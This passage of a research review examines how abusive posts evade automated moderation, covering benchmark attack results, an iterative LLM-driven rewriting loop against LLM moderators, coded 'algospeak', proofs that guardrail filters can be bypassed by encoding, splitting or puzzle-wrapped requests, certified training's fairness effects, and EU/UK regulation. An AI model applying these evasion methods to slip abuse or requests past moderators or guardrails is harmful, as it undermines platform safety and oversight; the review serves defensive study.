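Becker and colleagues repeated the attacks on three sets of 120 texts: the original set, a fresh random sample from the same collection, and texts from a new collection they generated themselves. Each table entry gives the attack success rates in percent for Perspective, OpenAI's newer moderation model and TweetHate, in that order.

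| Attack | Original texts | Fresh sample | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes (DeepWordBug) | 77.3 / 71.1 / 76.7 | 71.7 / 66.7 / 66.7 | 79.2 / 76.1 / 68.1 |
| Word swaps (TextFooler) | 96.6 / 99.1 / 97.5 | 88.3 / 91.7 / 99.1 | 91.7 / 96.5 / 97.5 |
| Paraphrase (BLOOMZ-3B) | 84.9 / 92.0 / 88.3 | 79.8 / 91.5 / 79.8 | 84.2 / 92.0 / 83.3 |

The fresh sample corrects a flaw in the original one. Shen's team had selected the original texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's service than it later used to judge the attacks, so six of the 120 texts passed the service before anyone altered them. Most success rates were lower on the fresh sample, but the attacks kept roughly the same ranking, and each still worked on most texts.

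The new collection is weaker evidence about newer generators. Becker and colleagues added GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the two OpenAI models produced no hate speech, even with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. All the hateful texts therefore came from the Mistral model and five older ones. A language model also labelled the texts, and when Becker's team checked a sample by hand, about one in five of those labelled hateful were not.

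Paraphrasing often weakened the abuse. For each of three detectors, Becker and colleagues checked ten paraphrases that had evaded detection. They judged that three, seven and eight of these, respectively, were as hateful as the original towards the same group. Shen and colleagues had found shares between 35% and 44%. Combining those shares with their success rates suggests that paraphrasing kept the full abuse and evaded detection for about 29% to 42% of texts. A stronger model might preserve more of the meaning, unless its safety training made it refuse the task.

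*HateBench* reports that detectors do worse on text from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5. For Perspective, much of the drop came from false flags, so it does not necessarily mean that newer models write subtler abuse. Its accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%, and 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

### An evader that learns from each rejection

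*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui et al., 2026) simulates a user who revises a post each time the platform blocks it. The researchers started with 5,002 posts on Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until other users reported them. The posts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the posts by content into 229 groups and looked for one rewriting strategy for each group.

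Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The moderation model passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. The language model compares each rewrite with the original and scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful intent still is.
4. It then proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if the group's score improves.

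The group's score is the average of b · c, where b is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if not, and c is the score from step 3. After 12 rounds, a rewrite counts as a success if it passes and c is at least 0.5.

Jian and colleagues tested 13 moderation models. The seven large ones, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 38.4% of the original posts on average. After 12 rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewrites succeeded against these models, compared with 91.2% against the six small ones.

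These rates count all posts, including those that the models missed before rewriting. Even if the models still missed all of those afterward, the attack must also have worked on about 68% of the posts that the large models flagged at first.

Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5% for the large models and a range from 46.8% for GPT-5.5 to 78.6% for GLM 5.1. The paper does not give a miss rate for abuse before rewriting, so it is unclear how much the rewriting raised it.

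Jian and colleagues describe their success rates as conservative. In a human check of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, 83.8% of those scoring at least 0.5 were still harmful, but so were 77% of those scoring below 0.5. The score is therefore a weak guide to whether a rewrite is still harmful. If 83.8% is typical, the 80.3% success rate would fall to about 67%, though counting the harmful rewrites that scored below 0.5 would raise it again.

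The success rate also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a success rate of 73.0% and Qwen3-32B had 39.9%. Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts as their human authors wrote them, so 12 rounds with Qwen3-32B barely improved on the original disguises. GPT-5.5 reached only 12.3%, because it refused most requests, added warnings or wrote something harmless.

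Real users also get less help than this simulated one, which sees the moderator's reasons, because platforms rarely explain why they blocked a post. However, successful rewrites can be reused. Between 49% and 55% of the rewrites developed against one leading model also got past another without further changes, about 14 to 21 percentage points more than the second model's miss rate on the original posts.

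Training on ordinary moderation data helped little. When Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, attack success rates changed by between −3.1 and +1.9 points. Because the benchmark contains no harmless posts, a model that blocked everything would look perfectly robust.

### Switching off attention heads

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* describes a repair that needs no retraining. The study's attack swaps words instead of rewriting the text, but half of the experiments use machine-written statements from ToxiGen and half use human-written comments from Jigsaw.

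BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the classifier's loss on attacked texts. If the loss fell, that head had contributed to the misclassifications. They then switched off the two most damaging heads in each classifier.

| Classifier and texts | Accuracy on attacked texts | Accuracy on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
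| BERT, human-written | 0.0% → 66.0% | 94.9% → 94.7% |
| RoBERTa, human-written | 0.0% → 73.1% | 94.5% → 93.9% |
| BERT, machine-written | 0.2% → 29.1% | 82.3% → 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, machine-written | 0.0% → 29.8% | 86.2% → 85.5% |

The repair seems easy to apply, but its recovery to 73.1% on human-written comments could consist entirely of corrected false flags, with no evasions caught. The attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 2,415 comments, and the pool contained only 583 toxic ones, so at least 76% of the successful attacks pushed harmless comments over the threshold.

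This is plausible because these heads mainly detect toxicity, and without them RoBERTa tends to score all text as less toxic. The drop on ordinary text looks small only because about 92% of the test comments were harmless. It grows with the share of toxic comments, and the trend implies a drop of about 41 points on toxic comments alone. A platform that used this repair against evasion would miss many undisguised insults.

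On machine-written text, adding attacked examples to the training data worked better, giving accuracies on attacked texts of 45.3% for BERT and 58.9% for RoBERTa. Switching off one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads recovered 37.3 points on attacked texts, but the study did not measure the effect on ordinary text.

### Coded words among real users

People also evade automated moderation without a language model's help, using coded language called "algospeak" that a wide audience can still understand. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the example of "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes TikTok users writing "leg booty" for "LGBT". Many people who use algospeak are not abusive. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use coded language because they expect excessive moderation to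 suppress ordinary posts.

A certificate based on a fixed synonym set does not cover words coined after the set was made. The platform can add a new word once moderators notice it, but it then needs new proofs, and users may already have switched to another one. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in videos that promote eating disorders, where users coin new terms to get around bans on the old ones.

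Edit-distance certificates do cover words that nobody has coined yet, but only because they allow any replacement, including a compliment.

An existing phrase can also acquire an abusive meaning. A comment containing the phrase still has the same text, so the classifier's verdict doesn't change and the certificate remains valid. But the certified verdict is now wrong because readers see the comment as abusive.

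Coded language can confuse readers as well as classifiers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each with seven strategies at five strengths. They then tested whether language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, recover the original words.

Half the statements escaped detection by GPT-4o-mini at about 2.7 code words per statement, but after just one code word, the model could recover the original only 40% of the time. Unfamiliar misspellings stayed readable, but the model still detected more than 80% of the statements at the highest strength.

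These figures suggest that readers stop understanding code words before the classifier stops detecting them. But the readers in this test were language models that shared no history with the writer. Members of an online community may already know the code, and Fillies and colleagues expect such groups to understand much more heavily disguised text. A test with human readers, using abuse rather than misinformation, would be more informative.

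### Whether a paraphrase could carry a certificate

To certify a comment x against paraphrasing, one would need a formal test M(x, x′) that equals 1 when two texts mean the same. The perturbation set would then be

P(x) = {x′ : M(x, x′) = 1},

and the certificate would have to prove that s(x′) > t for every text in it. This raises two separate problems. M has to agree with human readers, and someone has to bound the score over a set that no list or box describes.

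Embedding similarity is a poor choice of M for paraphrases. In Becker's experiments, the average similarity between a paraphrase and its original was about 0.55, whereas ToxicTrap rejected anything below 0.84. A threshold low enough to include most of these paraphrases would probably also admit many sentences with different meanings. The human check in *EvoHarmBench* showed that a language model's judgement is no safer.

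Relying on M is also circular, because a reliable M could itself serve as a toxicity classifier. The platform could keep a collection of known insults and flag any comment that M matched to one of them. Evaders would then look for paraphrases that M failed to recognise. The certificate would hold relative to M, but the weakness would have moved from f to M.

A more modest approach is to define P(x) as everything that one fixed paraphrasing model can produce. A platform could then sample from that model and bound the share of its paraphrases that pass. If the classifier flags all of 300 random paraphrases, the true share that passes is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This statistical guarantee does not cover other paraphrasing models or human writers. Even for the same model, if 1% of paraphrases pass, someone who draws 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes.

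### Two proofs about filters on language models

Two theoretical papers argue that filtering by meaning has limits that better engineering cannot remove. Both concern filters around language models, where the person trying to get past the filter also receives the output.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) note that language models can write and describe programs. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about what programs do correctly for every program. A filter that judged every possible output by its meaning would have to answer such questions. Their other arguments do not depend on this theorem. A user could ask the model to encode its answer so that only the user can decode it, or obtain a forbidden answer in pieces that each look harmless.

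The argument from Rice's theorem applies only weakly to comments. It concerns a filter that must be right about every program of any length, whereas a comment is short, and recognising an insult does not require predicting what a program will do. Encoding also works less well on a public forum, because the target and the audience have to understand the insult. Algospeak is a mild form of encoding that readers decode using community knowledge. The argument about pieces applies directly, since Roblox users already split phrases across messages that look harmless individually.

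*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker can then hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can tell such prompts from harmless ones. The proof shows that models with this weakness exist, but it does not show that every deployed model has it.

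This proof relies on the reader solving cryptographic puzzles, which people don't do when they read comments, so it does not apply to ordinary moderation. Human readers have a loosely similar advantage because they often know context the classifier doesn't have, such as an old joke or what two users argued about yesterday. That advantage comes from context rather than computation, and a platform could reduce it by giving the classifier the rest of the conversation. The proof is more relevant to guardrail classifiers, which are often much smaller than the models they protect.

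### Whether a partial certificate raises the evader's cost

Defenders of certificates can accept all of this and still reply that blocking some evasions is useful because it makes evading the classifier harder, provided that the remaining evasions take more effort than the blocked ones.

Becker's figures allow a rough test of this. The number of queries per useful evasion can be estimated as the average number of queries per text, divided by the attack success rate and then by the share of checked rewrites that stayed equally hateful. These estimates use the original 120 texts.

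| Detector | Word swaps (TextFooler) | Paraphrase (BLOOMZ-3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | about 417 | about 71 |
| OpenAI's newer model | about 447 | about 20 |
| TweetHate | about 236 | about 20 |

The shares come from only ten texts per entry, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap is large. Paraphrasing already took fewer queries than swapping words. A certificate that ruled out every word swap would not stop paraphrasing, and an evader who switched to it would need fewer attempts than before. The certificate could still help against people who type their own variants and don't think of rewriting the whole comment. It could also help if certified training made paraphrases less likely to evade the classifier. Neither *HateBench* nor *EvoHarmBench* tested a certified classifier, so their results can't confirm either benefit.

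A direct test would compare a certified classifier with an ordinary one that has the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate on undisguised abuse. The same evaders would attack both, using any rewriting they liked. Let E(q) be the share of comments for which an evader finds, within q submissions, a version that passes the classifier but that human readers still consider abusive. The certificate makes evasion harder if E(q) is clearly lower for the certified classifier at the values of q that real users reach, perhaps ten for a person and several hundred for a script.

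The test should also include evaders who prepare offline. When Becker and colleagues trained copies of the detectors and attacked the copies first, between 21% and 52% of the rewordings from the fresh sample passed the real detector on the first submission. Counting only submissions would greatly understate the effort behind those evasions, because the attacker had already made hundreds of queries per text to the copy.

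## Certified training and wrongful removals

Certified training can also change which harmless comments a classifier flags, and a platform that acts on those flags makes wrongful removals. These errors affect some users more than others. Abusive comments often name minority groups, so classifiers learn to treat the names as signs of abuse. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

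Certified training makes a network less dependent on any single word, so it might also reduce this bias. Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues tested that idea in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021).

### Robust training and equal error rates

The experiments used two tasks, only one of which concerns toxicity. That task uses about 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw, with labels for the groups that many of them mention. The other is to predict a person's occupation from an online biography.

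They trained a convolutional network with interval bounds and BERT with SAFER's random synonym swaps. The synonym lists did not include swaps from one demographic group to another. For example, the list for "girl" included "girls" and "women" but not "boy". In a second version, they added pairs such as "he" and "she".

They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups:

gap = Σ |rate for comments mentioning group g − overall rate|, summed over the groups.

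Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of all harmless comments, 9% of those mentioning gay people and 4% of those mentioning women. The two groups' rates differ from the overall rate by 4 points and 1 point, which add up to a false-flag gap of 0.05. The detection gap is calculated the same way, using the share of toxic comments caught. For toxicity, the researchers added the two gaps, and a total of zero means equal treatment. The groups are those mentioned in a comment, not those the commenter belongs to, so the effect on users is indirect.

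The table gives the toxicity results. AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The three debiasing methods are established ways to reduce bias without certified training.

| Network and training | AUC | False-flag gap | Detection gap | Total gap | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 | 27.0% |
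| Interval bounds | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 93.4% |
| Interval bounds with gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 | 91.2% |
| Debiasing by reweighting examples | 0.955 | 0.196 | 0.309 | 0.505 | 21.4% |
| Debiasing the embeddings | 0.951 | 0.221 | 0.304 | 0.525 | 40.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.955 | 0.198 | 0.293 | 0.491 | 64.4% |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 | 95.0% |
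| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 | 96.7% |
| BERT, SAFER with gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 | 91.7% |

Interval training cut the total gap by almost two thirds, while the debiasing methods barely changed it. SAFER cut it by about half.

### How much of the gain is fairness

A classifier that never flags anything has a total gap of zero. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out this weakness for the detection gap but don't report the underlying error rates, so it is hard to tell how much the weakness affects their results.

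The false-flag gap of 0.005 means that no group's false-flag rate differed from the overall rate by more than half a percentage point. The network may have treated harmless comments very evenly across groups, but such a small gap is suspicious because it could also result from flagging hardly any of them.

The certified accuracy doesn't show how often the network would wrongly remove harmless comments. About 8% of comments in this dataset are toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would have a certified accuracy of about 92%. If the test set had the same share, the interval-trained network could have scored its 93.4% while catching as few as 18% of toxic comments. Such a network would cause few wrongful removals, but only because it missed most of the abuse. The drop in AUC also matters, because it means the chance of ranking a harmless comment above a toxic one doubled,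 from 4.3% to 8.7%.

The BERT comparison has a different problem, which is that the extra certificates can hardly explain such a large change in fairness. Ordinary BERT already had 95.0% certified accuracy, and SAFER added only 1.7 points while halving the total gap. Ordinary BERT also ranked comments worse than the much simpler convolutional network, which suggests it was poorly trained. The paper lists one set of settings for BERT on this task, labelled as SAFER's, and says the experiments shared settings. The researchers also chose settings partly to keep the two gaps small on development data.

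A separate check supports the idea that robust training reduces reliance on group words. The researchers took 488 comments that the ordinary convolutional network had wrongly flagged and the interval-trained one had passed, and estimated the five words in each comment that mattered most to each network. Gender words appeared 37 times for the ordinary network and 23 times for the interval-trained one. But the researchers looked only at errors that interval training had corrected, not at any it had introduced.

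### Where fairness did not improve

Adding gender pairs to the synonym lists widened the toxicity gaps for both networks. Pruksachatkun's team suggests this happened because the pairs left out sexual orientation and non-binary gender. That omission could explain why the pairs did little to narrow the gaps, but not why the gaps widened.

Combining methods also gave mixed results. Interval training with reweighted examples had the smallest total gap, at 0.165, but its AUC fell to 0.889. The gap was 0.459 when interval training was combined with debiased embeddings and 0.473 when it was combined with adversarial debiasing, both far larger than with interval training alone.

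For biographies, the group measured only the detection gap, which interval training reduced from 0.131 to 0.127. The paper's text describes interval training as fairer than the debiasing methods on both tasks, but its table shows that all three debiasing methods did better on biographies, with gaps of 0.106 to 0.118. On this task the gender pairs did help, lowering the gap to 0.104 with interval training and to 0.097 with SAFER. Accuracy fell by three to five points in all four cases.

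### A later test with another kind of robustness

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) used the same Jigsaw data, but its robust training protects rare groups rather than guarding against word swaps. One version gives more weight to training comments from small groups. Another keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Neither version produces certificates, so the paper does not test certified training directly.

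Both versions got better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that mention none. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the benefit was uneven. With reweighting, the extra error rate fell from 9.3 to 6.9 points on comments mentioning Muslims but rose from 16.7 to 22.8 points on comments mentioning Black people.

Surana also found that some of the new errors received very high toxicity scores. Among harmless comments mentioning white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people, the ordinarily trained model scored none above 0.99, while the robust versions scored between 1.5% and 4.3% that high, including "His skin is white like the Clintons." A cautious platform that raised its removal threshold to 0.9 or even 0.95 would still remove these comments.

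The samples are small, with 276 comments mentioning white people and 146 mentioning Black people, and all the classifiers use DistilBERT. But the results still give reason not to judge fairness by one measure. The repair in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* also helped much more with attacked comments about some groups than about others.

### Stability without correctness

A certificate proves that a verdict is stable but doesn't prove that it is correct, and a platform checking a new comment has no correct label to compare the verdict with.

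In Garg's experiments, a method called blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same marker before classification. This guarantees identical scores for the two sentences about gay and straight people. Both scored 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier wrongly flags both. Another method trained the classifier to give paired sentences similar scores. It was also stable on this pair, but it scored both sentences 0.14 and so correctly left them unflagged.

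A certified mistake is worse than an ordinary one for the author of a harmless comment. Coral's comment software lets people edit a flagged comment and try again. If the flag is certified, every listed rewording, such as swapping in a gentler synonym, will also fail. This guarantee stops people from evading the filter, but it also limits how an innocent author can fix a comment. The author can still delete the offending word, rewrite the whole comment or ask a moderator to look at it.

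Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a classifier can be certified as stable and still be wrong. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% and altered images by hand, within the certified distance, until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of these images. Its certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that its label would stay the same even when the correct label had changed.

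They also prove that this is hard to avoid. Building a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Similarly, a reliable test for paraphrases could itself be used to detect toxicity.

Training for stability can make a classifier ignore changes that matter. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) used SAFER's synonym swaps to train BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Synonym attacks then succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 36% without this training. But when the researchers replaced a word with its antonym, which should usually change the right answer, BERT wrongly kept its old answer 63% of the time, up from 56%. Training it to separate antonyms as well lowered that figure to about 34%, though synonym attacks then succeeded 26%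 of the time. The researchers also tried toxicity comments but left out the results because adding toxic words fooled the available models almost every time, leaving no trade-off to study.

### Synonyms of different force

Suppose a synonym list contains "silly" and "idiotic", and a platform's rules allow "That was a silly idea" but not "That was an idiotic idea". A classifier that gives both sentences the same label must misclassify one of them.

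Moderation needs a one-sided guarantee that a flagged comment stays flagged when it is reworded, but this can cause wrongful removals. For example, a comment may be abusive with the word "idiotic" but harmless with "silly" in its place. If the classifier flags the "idiotic" version and certifies the flag against that substitution, it must also flag the "silly" version. If 90 people write "silly" and 10 write "idiotic", the platform catches 10 abusive comments and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones. A good classifier without the certificate could label all 100 correctly.

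A platform could avoid this by listing only substitutes at least as harsh as the original word, so that the certificate covers only those. The list for "idiotic" could include "moronic" but not "silly", because someone who changes "idiotic" to "silly" has softened the comment rather than evaded the filter. But someone would have to rank the words by harshness, and communities disagree about that.

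Identity words raise the same difficulty. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, with "That's so straight", which they don't. A classifier should not treat these two sentences alike, although it should treat "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" alike. No fixed list of word pairs can separate these cases, because both involve the same pair and differ only in the rest of the sentence.

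When Garg's team trained a classifier to ignore identity words, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and it caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. In 27 of the 83, the identity word was part of what made the comment toxic. The new classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments, and the average difference between groups in the rate of these errors fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points. However, the difference between groups in the share of abuse it caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points.

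### The price of a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold makes it easier to certify that toxic comments stay flagged, but the classifier also flags more harmless ones. Among the guardrail classifiers from Kezins and colleagues, BERT at a threshold of 0.13 flagged all 100 toxic evaluation texts and 59 of the 100 harmless ones.

Half of those texts were toxic, whereas most comments on a real platform are harmless. If a share π of comments is toxic, and the classifier flags a share r of the toxic comments and a share f of the harmless ones, then

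share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 comments are toxic. BERT would flag all 100 of them, along with 5,841 (59%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 100 of its 5,941 flags, or 1.7%, would be right. The table repeats the calculation for the other classifiers and thresholds.

| Classifier and threshold | Toxic comments caught, of 100 | Harmless comments flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right |
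|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.13 | 100 | 5,841 | 1.7% |
| BERT, 0.48 | 86 | 594 | 12.6% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 100 | 8,217 | 1.2% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 85 | 2,475 | 3.3% |
| Llama, 0.80 | 100 | 297 | 25.2% |

At the lower threshold, BERT catches 14 more toxic comments than at the higher one but wrongly flags 5,247 more harmless comments, or about 375 for each additional toxic comment caught.

Certifying BERT's single box of toxic texts would require a threshold below 0.070, the lowest score of any text in the box. With a threshold that low, BERT would flag at least the same 59 harmless texts.

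These rates come from only 100 harmless texts. Llama flagged three of them, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The texts are also statements about minority groups, taken from ToxiGen, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary comments. The 59% may therefore be too high for a whole forum. But it may be realistic for people who write about those groups, in which case those people would suffer most of the wrongful removals.

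### Using certificates to choose comments for review

A platform could keep its existing removal threshold instead of lowering it, and use certificates only to decide which of the remaining comments a moderator should read. Comments that the classifier passes with a certificate stay up. If it passes a comment without one, a moderator checks the comment, because listed swaps might have disguised an insult. The comment is not removed automatically and can stay up while it awaits review.

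The workload depends on how many comments receive certificates. The interval-trained toxicity network had a certified accuracy of 93.4%, so at most 660 of 10,000 similar comments would lack a certificate. With ordinary training, the number could be as high as 7,300. A busy platform would need certified training to keep the queue manageable, but it would then have the interval-trained network's lower AUC.

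A platform could avoid the wrongful removals caused by certified training by running two classifiers. The ordinary one would decide on removals, and the certified one would only select comments for review. If the certified classifier provably flags every listed rewording of an insult, each version would reach a moderator even when the ordinary classifier missed it. The certified classifier's false flags would take up moderators' time but would not remove any comments by themselves.

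This arrangement helps with missed abuse but does nothing for harmless comments that the ordinary classifier already removes. A platform could send only its uncertain flags to moderators and act automatically on the rest. Surana tested a similar policy, using the classifier's confidence instead of certificates. With ordinary training, setting aside the least confident 30% of verdicts cut the overall error rate on the remaining comments from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments mentioning white people was still 11.4 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group, because the classifier made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

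Certified flags would probably have the same weakness, because comments that score far above the threshold are easier to certify. Moderators would then never see the wrongful removals that authors are least able to fix by rewording. A platform that uses certificates this way should also have people check a random sample of certified flags and compare the error rates for comments about different groups.

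## What the law asks platforms to show about automated moderation

A platform can keep the results of its own checks private unless a law makes it publish them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the main such law in the European Union. It requires large platforms to report error rates, assess risks and pay for audits. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require detection tools that meet accuracy standards, but only for two kinds of illegal content. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires resistance to adversarial inputs, but that requirement doesn't cover ordinary comment moderation. None of these laws requires a robustness certificate.

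### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. A service that uses automated tools must describe them, state their precise purposes and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small firms are exempt, which excludes many forums, unless they run a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Very large platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by language.

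*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template for these reports. The European Commission says readers can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms.

Article 15 does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the literal meaning, the share of verdicts that are correct, is unsuitable when one class is rare. They also object that the Act doesn't specify which texts to test on or who decides the right answers. They argue for reporting precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of violating content that the system catches.

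Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and a classifier flags 60 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 99.2%, while its precision and recall are both 60%. Now suppose users reword the 60 abusive comments it flagged, and the classifier misses all of them. Recall falls to zero, but accuracy only falls to 98.6%, so a platform could report an error rate of 1.4% while missing every abusive comment.

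Recall is harder to measure because someone has to read comments that the classifier passed. Wei and colleagues suggest reducing this work by using a trained classifier to divide comments into groups, then sampling each group at a different rate. Evasion makes this less reliable because a successful rewording can get a very low score, and a platform would normally sample low-scoring comments at a low rate. If 30 evasions sit among 9,000 low-scoring comments and moderators read 100 of those comments at random, they will miss all 30 about 72% of the time.

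The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that counts of a system's own decisions cannot reveal mistakes unless people judge those decisions. Platforms must also send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, but a comment that passes unnoticed produces no statement. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests Instagram's disclosures for consistency and treats mismatches as possible signs of misreporting. This can expose poor record-keeping, but consistent reports could all omit the same evasions.

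User disputes provide some outside evidence about posts that platforms leave up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that hears disputes about six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. In the year to March 2026, the body reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). This figure isn't a miss rate for classifiers, because users chose which decisions to dispute and the figure combines decisions by software and by moderators. It also doesn't show how many of the posts used disguised wording.

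Article 15 does not mention disguised wording either. A platform can therefore comply without publishing any figure for adversarial text.

### Risk assessments, audits and complaints

Article 34 also requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They have to consider how their moderation systems affect those risks, and whether "intentional manipulation of their service" contributes to them. The Act gives inauthentic use and automated exploitation as examples of such manipulation. A script that rewords abuse until it passes moderation would fit that description well, though it is less clear whether one person typing variants of an insult would.

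Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Possible measures include adapting content moderation and "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems", but the article doesn't specify what kind of test to use. A platform could run ToxicTrap against its classifier, compute certificates, or do neither if it can justify other measures.

Under Article 37, an outside auditor can question that choice. At least once a year, very large platforms must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance with these duties. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors write a report with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they also recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it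 will carry them out or why it won't.

Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant innovations, because critics had long dismissed transparency reports as public relations that nobody could verify. KPMG (2026) compared published audit reports and found that results are steadily improving, but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult.

Auditors' access matters for certificates because checking many of them requires the model's weights, which an auditor could reasonably argue are relevant data. But auditors judge compliance with the Act, which sets no minimum resistance to rewording.

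Article 20 addresses individual mistakes by giving users at least six months to complain about a removal. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Even a certified flag therefore needs human attention once the post's author complains, which is important for wrongful removals that the author cannot fix by rewording. The procedure does less to prevent evasion, because a disguised insult that nobody reports never enters it.

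### The UK's standards for accredited technology

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a Technology Notice, which can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. The scheme does not cover ordinary insults, but it is informative because it is a regulator's detailed attempt to define acceptable evidence for a moderation tool.

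Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains the draft standards that it sent to the government in May. They cover four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each principle has several objectives, and assessors grade a developer's evidence on questions under each objective. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns 0. The score for an objective is

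100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions).

A tool must score at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each of the four principles. Its overall score, a weighted average of the principle scores, must also be at least 60, but any tool that scores at least 60 on each principle already meets this condition.

Developers must report the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it. The score of 80 rates the quality of the evidence, not how often the tool is right.

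Adversarial rewording comes under Objective 3.5, which requires that a tool "can effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks". In annexes to the same statement, Ofcom gives three sample questions for this objective, on measures against circumvention, adaptation to new kinds of altered input, and simulated attacks. A developer could get no marks for simulated attacks, full marks on one of the other questions and partial marks on the other, and still pass with a score of 100 × 6/15 = 40. The robustness principle as a whole requires a score of 60, but it also includes questions about recovery from failures and coping with peak demand, so strong answers there could make up the difference.

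Ofcom's actual questions may differ from the samples, but with these three, a tool could pass without any evidence that it withstands an attack. A developer could submit certificates to support its answers, but proofs alone might not earn full marks because the sample question calls for simulation results.

Ofcom had also consulted on adding independent performance tests to the review of documents. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory tests for now on legal, technical and cost grounds. The government published the standards on 4 September 2026, according to its notice *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Next, under Ofcom's plans (Ofcom, 2025), Ofcom or a body it appoints will set up the accreditation process. Ofcom cannot order a service to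 use a tool until that tool is accredited.

### The AI Act's robustness duty

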